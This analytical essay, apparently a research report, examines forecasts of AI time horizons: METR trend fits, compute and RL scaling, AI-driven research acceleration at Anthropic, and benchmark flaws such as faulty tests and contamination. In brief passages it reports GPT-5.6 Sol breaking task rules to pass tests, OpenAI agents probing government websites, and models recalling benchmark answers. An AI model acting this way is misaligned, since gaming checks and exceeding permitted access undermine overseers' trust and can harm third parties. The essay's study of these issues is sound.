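If the horizon doubles every four months, growth is exponential and ten doublings take 40 months. Growth is faster than exponential if the doublings get shorter. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 26 months. Infinitely many would take only 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite by a fixed date. If each doubling instead took 10% longer than the last, ten would take 64 months. On a curve that levels off, the horizon approaches a ceiling and never passes it.

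Exponential growth in the horizon makes sense if developers increase compute and other inputs by the same factor every year, and each doubling of the horizon requires the same proportional increase in those inputs. Growth could be faster if agents get better at correcting their mistakes. One uncorrected error can ruin a long task, but a year-long task might be little harder than a week-long one for an agent that fixed its errors as fast as it made them. A limited gain in skill could then lengthen the horizon enormously. Growth might level off if developers run out of money, chips or data, or if very long tasks depend on skills that current training barely improves.

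The results so far fit all of these stories. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis of the Time Horizon 1.1 results, models each task's difficulty as depending on the time humans take to complete it, plus a random part. It estimates the tasks' difficulties, the models' abilities and the trend in ability together. Its Bayesian method starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and uses the data to narrow that range.

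The reanalysis fitted four curves to ability against release date. A straight line means the horizon grows exponentially, and a quadratic curve means it grows faster than exponentially. A power law can bend either way, and the fourth curve levels off. All four matched the data about equally well but gave different dates for reaching very long horizons.

| Curve for ability | One-month horizon | 95% interval | 125-year horizon | 95% interval |
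|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |

The curve that levels off almost never reaches a horizon of one month or 125 years. The other three curves reach one month within ten months of one another, but their dates for 125 years are more than two and a half years apart. The intervals are also too narrow, because the calculation treats the human times as exact.

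The table seems to use "month" to mean a calendar month of about 730 hours. At the straight-line fit's doubling time of 4.3 months, Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes would grow to a working month of 167 hours by about September 2027, a year earlier than the date in the table.

The data show a slight hint of acceleration, since the power-law fit gave no support to slower-than-exponential growth. But when the reanalysis used a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, the estimate of that date hardly moved from the starting assumption, which means the data contained almost no information about it.

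A commenter from METR expected that adding results back to 2019 would favour the straight line or a gentle power law, but the four curves still fitted about equally well. None captured a visible bend in the trend around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A forecaster who prefers one curve for a date in the 2030s therefore needs a reason from outside METR's data.

### Are the 80% horizons ten times too long?

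The reanalysis also claims that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten. The claim depends on what "80% success at one hour" means. It could mean that the model has an 80% chance of solving a one-hour task of average difficulty, or that it would solve 80% of one-hour tasks picked at random.

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task of average difficulty. Half of all one-hour tasks are easier, and its chance on those is 97%. The other half are harder by the same amount on the logit scale, and its chance on those is 35%. Its average success rate on one-hour tasks is then 66%. The hard tasks lower the average by more than the easy ones raise it, because an 80% chance has less room to rise than to fall. If the model's chance on the average task is 50%, the two effects cancel out and the definitions agree.

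METR originally reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reanalysis gives 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for tasks picked at random. The second definition is more useful because people who use an agent face the whole mixture of tasks.

Commenters who work with METR accepted that definition but disputed the result. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, so the spread in difficulty already flattens the curve. The reanalysis's author conceded that it was wrong to say METR measures only tasks of average difficulty. One of the commenters, a statistician, had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models.

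The statistician thought the difference came from tasks whose human times were estimated. He or she recalled that only about 60% of the estimates METR could check were within a factor of three of the measured time. The reanalysis treats errors in these estimates as real differences in difficulty, which shortens the 80% horizon. A tenfold correction is therefore probably much too large, though the right size is still unclear.

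If the correction were right, it would delay the forecasts by more than the maximum of about a year given in the reanalysis's summary. In the detailed results, the forecast date for a one-month horizon at 80% success moves 20 months later with the straight line, from February 2029 to October 2030, and 11 months later with the quadratic curve.

### Which years to fit

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching a working month of 167 hours from there takes 3.8 doublings. The forecast date depends on which of METR's doubling times the forecaster uses and on the starting horizon, which could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

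| Models in the fit | Doubling time | From 5 hours | From 12 hours | From 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2024 | 89 days | May 2027 | January 2027 | June 2026 |
| From 2023 | 131 days | November 2027 | June 2027 | July 2026 |
| From 2019 | 196.5 days | October 2028 | February 2028 | October 2026 |

From a 12-hour starting point, changing which years the trend is fitted to moves the forecast date by 13 months. The statistical uncertainty within a single fit is smaller. The reanalysis's 95% interval for the doubling time, 3.7 to 5.1 months, would put the date between April and September 2027.

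The argument for fitting only recent years is that developers now train models differently, so GPT-2's performance is weak evidence of how well current methods will work. But a short period may capture a burst of progress that won't last. The years since 2019 include several changes in how developers build models, so the average rate of progress over that period is a better guide if more such changes are likely before the forecast date. The fit from 2024 is therefore better suited to a six-month forecast than a five-year one.

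More careful statistics would change the dates much less. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertain human completion times, failed human attempts and tasks that no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. At 131 days per doubling, a 10% change moves the working-month date by about seven weeks.

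Taking failed human attempts into account changed the horizons themselves more, raising them by 28% to 47%, because tasks look harder once the people who gave up are included. This would bring the date forward by seven to ten weeks. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3 and shift the date by about five months.

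ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, the longest tasks would take a typical professional more time than METR recorded, and horizons would be growing faster than the fitted trend.

METR found in November 2026 that some abilities were still growing exponentially. This supports extending the trend line a little further, but forecasters still need another basis for choosing which past years to fit.

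### Compute, money and better methods

Training compute is the easiest cause of the trend to reason about, because chips and electricity are scarce and cost money. If compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, the doubling time of METR's time horizon would lengthen from about four months to seven and a half. The horizon, which is 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, would then reach 167 hours in about mid-2028.

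This estimate is probably optimistic, since researchers also need compute to test new algorithms. At the low end of Ho and colleagues' range, the horizon would take almost two years to double.

Continued growth in compute requires continued growth in spending. Increasing compute at the recent pace beyond about 2030 would cost trillions of dollars, so many forecasters expect growth to slow around then. Higher revenue from AI could delay the slowdown. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first part of 2026, it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year.

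Todd points out that much of this apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic, the faster-growing company, making up more of the total. Its revenue has grown tenfold a year, and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Suppose one company earns 9 and triples its revenue every year, while another earns 1 and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

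The trend in frontier models can bend upwards for a similar reason. It follows whichever developer has the best model, so it gets steeper when a fast-improving company overtakes a slower one. After that, the trend should continue at the new leader's rate of progress, so a forecaster who expected it to keep getting steeper would overestimate future capabilities.

### Was reinforcement learning a one-time boost?

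Some forecasters expected the fast growth since 2024 to be temporary. Developers had only just begun using reinforcement learning on a large scale, and it took up a small part of their compute, so they could increase that part quickly without spending much more overall.

Suppose pretraining uses 99 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1. Raising reinforcement learning to 10 units adds only 9% to the total. Raising it to 100 adds another 83%, and raising it to 1,000 multiplies the total by more than five. If each tenfold increase brings the same gain in ability, the third gain takes a hundred times as much added compute as the first. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total compute budget.

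On this argument, growth should slow to about one doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. The models would keep the gains from the faster period. Two years of doubling every three and a half months makes the horizon about 11 times longer than two years of doubling every seven months. The slowdown might not matter much for forecasting the next milestone. If the horizon doubled every 89 days until August 2026 and every 196.5 days after that, it would still grow from 12 hours to 167 hours by July 2027, a month later than with a steady doubling time of 131 days.

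There is good evidence that reinforcement learning contributed to the faster growth, since the acceleration Epoch AI found came from reasoning models, which developers train heavily this way. But the expected slowdown hadn't appeared by September 2026, when Epoch AI's estimate of the growth rate for reasoning models was still close to the rate it had measured up to the end of 2025.

The argument may still prove right in 2027. Reinforcement learning also has a limit that more compute doesn't remove. Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A forecast for coding tasks with automatic tests is safer in this respect than one for software work in general.

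### Progress inside Anthropic

If AI models speed up AI research, a trend line fitted to earlier years will underestimate later progress. Until recently, outsiders had little evidence on whether this was happening because developers hold the relevant data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study so far. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, and conducted about 15 interviews.

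The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. From all the evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

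METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If growth is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, growth without the use of AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

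If the index kept its past relation to the time horizon, growth 1.9 times as fast would cut a doubling time of 89 days to 47. The interval for that multiple, 1.5 to 2.8, gives doubling times between 32 and 59 days. This assumes that the relation holds for models much stronger than those used to estimate it, and that other developers have sped up as much as Anthropic.

The estimate of 1.9 is a ratio, so it depends on how fast Anthropic was improving before October 2025, and METR acknowledges that this earlier rate may have been unusually low. If a normal rate would have been 20% higher, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. Another weakness is that the index concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to check. But METR also says that some growth rates had increased further just before the study ended, and that the index has sometimes understated growth in practical usefulness.

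Choosing a comparison's starting date after seeing where the scores began to rise can also exaggerate an acceleration. Ho and colleagues' test often found accelerations in simulated data that had none. Even so, the lower end of METR's interval is a 50% increase, which would be hard to explain by chance alone.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it cut most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says the public now has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it is "hard to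 say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research.

METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, AI companies do give it access and tokens. There's little sign in this case that METR told Anthropic what it wanted to hear. METR said Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz notes on his blog, thezvi, that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up before the study.

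### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures than METR did. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, users of the strongest internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and question framing, and had cited research showing that people estimate such effects badly.

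Both figures could still be roughly right. Suppose AI makes half of the work behind a new model 12 times faster, while the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before. The whole process then takes 1/2 + 1/24, or about 54%, of the original time, which makes it 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the process would be only twice as fast. A forecaster who applied the twelvefold gain to the whole process would overestimate the speedup by a factor of more than six.

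Counts of code have a similar problem. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as before 2025. Agents that write longer programs to do the same job would raise the count without advancing research. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

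Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not show how far developers have automated their research. They propose also tracking other measures, such as the share of a company's research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. A large shift from salaries to compute would suggest that machines were taking over work people used to do.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates that, from March to October, its agents' success rate on individual research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. But success varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI says people remain a core part of the research.

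Human judgement is also hard to replace. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's employees didn't consider any of the designs useful. If models get faster at coding but not at deciding what to try, human decisions will take up a growing share of the time between one model and the next.

### Does the speed-up feed on itself?

AI could make research twice as fast once, after which progress would still be exponential, with a shorter but constant doubling time. Or each improved model could speed up research further, so that the doubling time keeps shrinking. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper that models this feedback and whether it could be strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself.

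Even if AI speeds up AI research, the doublings may not get faster, because research also tends to get harder as the easier ideas run out. Suppose each doubling of the horizon makes research 20% faster, but the next doubling requires 30% more work. The next doubling then takes 1.3/1.2 times as long as the last one, or about 8% longer, so progress slows even though AI is helping more. If research instead becomes 30% faster and the next doubling requires only 20% more work, each doubling takes about 8% less time than the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 131 days, infinitely many doublings would then take a total of about four years and eight months.

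METR's 1.9 is the ratio of average growth over one year to average growth before it, so either a single jump in speed or a continuing acceleration could have produced it. To tell which, a forecaster would need to know whether progress was faster at the end of the year than at the start. METR saw hints that some growth rates were still increasing, but it also found that AI mostly assisted researchers and rarely made fully autonomous contributions.

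METR found no evidence of limits on algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this, because its view of the possible limits changed several times as it got more detailed information. The finding doesn't extend to 2030, when the supply of money and chips may matter more.

Many forecasters moved their dates earlier after the study came out. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi welcomes the change but warns that small differences in the rate of acceleration can shift the forecast dates greatly. The two cases above differ by only ten percentage points in each assumption, yet progress slows in one and the horizon becomes infinite within five years in the other.

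### What public releases miss

METR's acceleration estimate of 1.9 includes unreleased models. Three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026. An earlier calculation in Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 lacked the newest results and gave 1.7. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at the same rate.

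If a company always waits four months before releasing a model, its public releases improve as fast as its internal models and trail them by four months. The two trends have different slopes only while the delay is changing. Suppose the delay grows from two months to six over a year. The public then sees eight months of progress in twelve, and a line fitted to that year's public models has a slope one third lower than the internal trend. When the company shortens the delay again, public releases make progress look faster than it is internally.

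Public models matter most to most users of a forecast, because nobody outside the company can run its internal models. But the internal models matter more to someone who wants warning of dangerous abilities or faster AI research, and a forecast based on release dates will give that warning too late.

Pauses can mislead a forecaster in a similar way. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. thezvi mentions in *AI #196* that the company had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November. A new release soon after a pause doesn't show that the pause had no effect, since the company may have trained much of the model beforehand.

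If only one developer pauses, the frontier may keep moving because another company sets the next record. If all the leading developers stopped for three months and then continued at their old pace, every later milestone would arrive three months late. With a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon after the pause would be 38% shorter than without it. An agreement to halve the pace would have a larger effect over time, because it would double the doubling time for as long as it lasted.

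## How do changes in testing distort the trend?

A trend line compares models fairly only if all of them took the same test under the same conditions. Testers raise token budgets, replace faulty tasks and revise their figures for how long tasks take humans, and any of these changes can look like progress or hide it. A test can also change in difficulty without anyone editing it, for example when its solutions end up in training data.

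Some changes affect only the level of the trend, as when an error doubles every model's measured horizon. An error that grows from older to newer models changes the slope, which makes the forecast more wrong the further ahead it reaches. Suppose true horizons double every six months, and the testing conditions double the measured horizon of the newest model but don't affect a model released two years earlier. Measured horizons then double five times in two years instead of four, so the measured doubling time is 4.8 months. Three years later, the forecast horizon is 5.7 times the true one.

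Testers can keep a change in the test from distorting the slope by re-running old models. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits it uses for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. It re-ran key models, and its default graph now shows only results from the new version. That keeps the graph consistent but leaves out any model Epoch AI hasn't re-run. Adding a fixed correction to the old scores would work only if the upgrade had helped all models equally. METR's change of task suite in January 2026, for example, affected models very unequally, lowering the first GPT-4's time horizon by 35% and raising GPT-5's by 55%.

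The effect of changing the test is also easy to confuse with the effect of changing the years used for the fit. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the new suite, reported that METR's growth estimate had risen from about 3.3-fold a year to about tenfold. But the old suite also gives tenfold growth for models released from 2024, so the later starting year is enough to explain the increase.

### Larger budgets help newer models more

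Testers limit the tokens, steps, time or money an agent can use, so that tests stay affordable and comparable. In cyber tests, the exact limit used to matter little. Agents lost track of what they had tried or couldn't recover from a mistake, so a larger budget mostly added cost.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed around November 2025. AISI and the security company Irregular each ran some of their private cyber tasks on frontier models released before and during that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (rounds of the loop between model and scaffold). AISI also used a tool that condensed the record of earlier steps so that the model could take in more of it at once.

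Older and newer models both did better with larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more. The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size and solved some tasks for the first time. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Each doubling of the token budget raised success rates by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model might score 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling.

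Newer models gain more from each doubling of the token budget, so the budget affects the slope of a trend as well as its level. Suppose an older model scores 20% with 2 million tokens and gains 2 points per doubling, while a newer one scores 30% and gains 6. The gap between them grows from 10 points with 2 million tokens to about 29 points with 50 million.

A fixed low budget understates newer models' capabilities more than older ones', which makes progress look too slow. But if testers give each new model as much budget as it can use, its score is no longer comparable with older models' scores. In the example, the older model would keep its recorded 20% and the newer one would get 58%, a rise of 38 points instead of 29. Lyptus's rerun raises the same comparability problem, because a fivefold budget more than tripled GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon. AISI chose comparability when it set a limit of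 2.5 million tokens for its own horizon estimates.

The best solution is to test every model at several token budgets and publish the full curve of performance against budget. With AISI's 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. Some of Irregular's hardest tasks cost nearly $100 per attempt. At AISI's average, running a hundred tasks ten times each would cost about $10,000 per model. A government institute can afford that, but each further performance gain of the same size requires doubling the budget.

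Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If a $2 attempt succeeds 5% of the time, each success costs $40. If a $10 attempt succeeds 30% of the time, the cost per success falls to $33, but if a $20 attempt succeeds only 35% of the time, it rises to $57. Testers could set every model's budget by the same rule, choosing the amount that minimizes that model's cost per success. The results would still understate the danger from an attacker who cares more about breaking in than about the cost.

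The study covers only cyber tasks, and AISI says it had too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely. METR's results suggest that very large budgets may not help as much on some software tasks. If so, a fixed budget distorts coding trends less than cyber trends.

### When models stop failing

To measure a model's ability, testers need some tasks that it fails. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite take a person 16 hours or longer. That is too few for the strongest models, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of five 16-hour tasks, its results are independent, and its success curve has a slope β of 1.

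| True 50% horizon | Chance of solving each task | Chance of solving all five | Chance of solving exactly four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 50% | 3% | 16% |
| 32 hours | 67% | 13% | 33% |
| 64 hours | 80% | 33% | 41% |
| 256 hours | 94% | 74% | 23% |
| 1,024 hours | 98% | 93% | 7% |

If the model solves all five tasks, its horizon is probably longer than 16 hours, but the result sets no upper limit, because longer horizons fit it better. A single failure would make a horizon of 1,024 hours unlikely, but anything from 32 to 256 hours would still be plausible. Repeating the same five tasks helps less than adding new ones, because a model often gets the same result each time it attempts a given task.

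The effect on the trend depends on how the forecaster handles these models. Suppose five models come out four months apart with true horizons of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours. If the forecaster records the last three as 16 hours, a straight-line fit gives a doubling time of eight months instead of four. Leaving out the strongest models may also make the slope too low, because the missing models are likely to be those that did unusually well for their release date. Forecasters may leave models out unintentionally, since METR publishes a horizon only when it has an estimate it "can stand behind". If the forecaster instead uses the fitted curve's estimate for each model, the newest points are very noisy and can make the slope too high or too low.

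It is safer to record such a result as "at least 16 hours" and use a statistical method that accepts lower limits. The much longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026 raise the ceiling, but they also change the test.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

On SWE-bench Verified, some tests reject correct solutions, so even a perfect programmer might not score 100%. By February 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task.

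They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of the code that a correct solution didn't need. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that weren't in the description. One task, for example, is to change a program that draws diagrams of code. Its tests require a new function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't include that name, so a working solution that uses any other name fails.

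The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the full set of 500, compared with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5% to 10% error rate. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. On the logit scale, which forecasters use to extend a logistic curve, going from 74.9% to 80.9% is a gain of 0.35 if the maximum is 100%, but 1.25 if the maximum is 83.6%. Overly strict tests therefore lower scores throughout and flatten the slope near the top, which changes how a forecaster should read the slowdown.

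Prior exposure to the answers has the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points on the full benchmark. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included this parameter and the correct software version in which it was introduced.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Because GPT-5 knew the answers, a second AI model checked that it hadn't revealed too much whenever a model showed strong signs of having seen a task. OpenAI also found evidence that models do better on tasks they saw in training.

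If newer models have seen more of the answers than older ones, the trend is too steep. The audit can't show by how much, because it tested only recent models and didn't estimate how many points each one gained from seeing the answers.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, after the audit described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers working in parallel counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

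The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of those, so they can't all be impossible. Some faults make a task easier, because tests that check too little accept incomplete solutions. For 9.4% of the tasks, this was the problem the engineers chose most often.

However, broken tasks can't explain the whole rise. Even if models had gone from failing all of them to passing all of them, that would account for about 30 of the 57 points, and the other 27 would have to come from sound tasks. Models did improve on the benchmark, but it is very uncertain by how much.

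### Errors in human times

METR compares every model with the same human completion times, so errors in those times mostly affect the level of the trend. METR (2026) leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. It also estimates that arithmetic means would make the measured times about 25% longer than geometric means do. With a doubling time of 131 days, raising every horizon by 25% would make forecast dates about six weeks earlier.

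Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of its peers. Most of the people METR hires attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so they are certainly not typical. But if they are faster than ordinary professionals by the same factor on every task, the doubling time is still right.

The robustness check that ErnestScribbler published in November 2026 supports the same conclusion. METR's original analysis treats each task's human time as exact, whereas ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through to the results. This widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

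The slope changes only if the error depends on task length. Suppose the people METR times work at a typical speed on ten-minute tasks but twice as fast as typical on ten-hour ones. If METR then recorded a rise from ten minutes to ten hours, the rise in typical professional time would be from ten minutes to 20 hours, and a measured doubling time of 131 days would really be 112 days. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test for such an error.

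Even accurate human times may be a poor guide to how hard a task is for an AI model. METR fits its curve by assuming that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* replaced this assumption with a flexible curve fitted to the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly increased as task length rose from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

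This could make progress look too fast in 2023 and 2024, when the leading models were passing through that range. It is less likely to explain the pace since then. According to Lee, o1 had a horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024. To reach Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon had to double about every three and a half months. If Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon was only five hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time was still less than five months.

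### Fourteen tasks

In 2025, the leading models' horizons rose from about one hour to more than four. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that METR's suite then had only 14 tasks that took people one to four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks but none of the six that took two to four hours, most of which were capture-the-flag tasks. METR put the model's horizon at 59 minutes.

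With 14 tasks, a measured success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. If the horizon depended only on those tasks, an error of that size would change it by a factor of 1.7 when the curve's slope β is 1, or 2.6 when the curve is as flat as METR's original curve for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's fit also uses shorter and longer tasks, which reduces the error but makes the result depend more on the assumed shape of the curve.

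The topics of METR's tasks are public, and many of the tasks are security competitions or machine-learning problems. According to the critique, developers train models heavily on these kinds of work for their own reasons, so the suite measures what they are already trying to improve. The critique doesn't claim that they train models to do well on the suite itself. If developers' focus on these kinds of work has increased over time, the slope for METR's tasks is steeper than it would be for a broader mix of software work.

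The critique also suggested that METR's logistic curve produced the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee replied that other curves relating success to task length also give an exponential trend. The employee said the trend appears because the suite's task lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale while models' raw scores rise at a steady rate.

Small differences in raw score become large differences in horizon. One commenter gives raw scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 had about three times the horizon of o3, so each doubling of the horizon corresponds to only about six points. If a testing change raised only the newest model's score by three points, its horizon would rise by around 40%, which would look like more than two months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

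### Three horizons for one model

Scoring rules can matter even more. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had broken the tasks' rules more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold, and its estimated 50% horizon depended on how METR scored the attempts that broke the rules.

| Scoring of rule-breaking attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
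|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, equal to about 20 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. Counting the rule-breaking attempts as failures makes the horizon too short if the model could have solved some of the tasks within the rules, and counting them as successes makes it too long if the model couldn't have solved them all that way. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. It also favours the model if rule-breaking was more common on tasks it would have failed.

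How rule-breaking attempts are scored hardly affects the results of a model that seldom makes them. The scoring choice therefore changes the trend's slope whenever these attempts become more or less common from one generation of models to the next. METR's standard method treats all models alike, but if newer models break the rules more often, it will increasingly understate what those models could do while following the rules.

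METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models on software and research tasks, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Using the trend is reasonable for judging the model's risks, but it means a forecaster can't treat METR's conclusion as independent evidence that the trend continued.

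## Did trend forecasts for coding agents come true?

Forecasters who extended trends in early 2025 slightly overestimated the best scores on SWE-bench Verified but underestimated the scores of agents with simple scaffolds. Those who relied on METR's long-run trend greatly underestimated its 50% time horizon.

### SWE-bench Verified

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified and agents with a simple scaffold would solve 54%. Both forecasts used the two-step method, which predicts Elo rating from release date and then score from Elo rating. Elsewhere the paper gives the forecasts as 85% and 55%, so errors of a point or two aren't very meaningful.

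OpenAI put the best score in February 2026 at 80.9%, which Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 using its own scaffold. The forecast was about six points too high. The forecast curve passes 80.9% around October 2025 and rises from 87% in January 2026 to 90% in March, so agents reached 80.9% one or two months later than forecast.

The forecast for simple scaffolds was further off, and it was too low instead of too high. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 74% of tasks in the SWE-bench website's ranking, which tests every model with the same minimal scaffold. The researchers had forecast 54% for January 2026 and 90% for January 2028. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 74% in November 2026, so simple agents reached that score about a year earlier than forecast. The website's scaffold differs from the one the researchers used, which may explain some of the 20-point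 gap between 54% and 74%.

Both errors probably arose partly because reasoning models can plan a fix, check it and try again without much prompting, so an elaborate scaffold adds less. The best public scaffold had added 29 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, and the forecasts implied a 33-point gap from scaffolding in January 2026. The actual gap was about seven points.

Both forecasts were still much better than assuming no change. The best score was about 64% in April 2025, so a forecast of no change would have been 17 points too low. For simple agents, a forecast that the best score would stay at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 33% would have been about 41 points too low, twice the error of the actual forecast.

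The researchers also forecast that the best agents would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. The forecast was a month early, but progress didn't follow the smooth curve, because the best score barely moved after November and then rose 13 points in one step.

Reaching 90% also meant something different from what forecasters had in mind in 2025. About 16% of the tasks were seriously faulty, so Claude Mythos Preview must have passed at least 60% of the faulty ones to score 93.9%. It may have guessed what the tests required or seen the answers in training.

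### RE-Bench

Pimpale and colleagues forecast that agents would score 0.73 on RE-Bench, a machine-learning research benchmark, by January 2026. They expected agents to match the human expert score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

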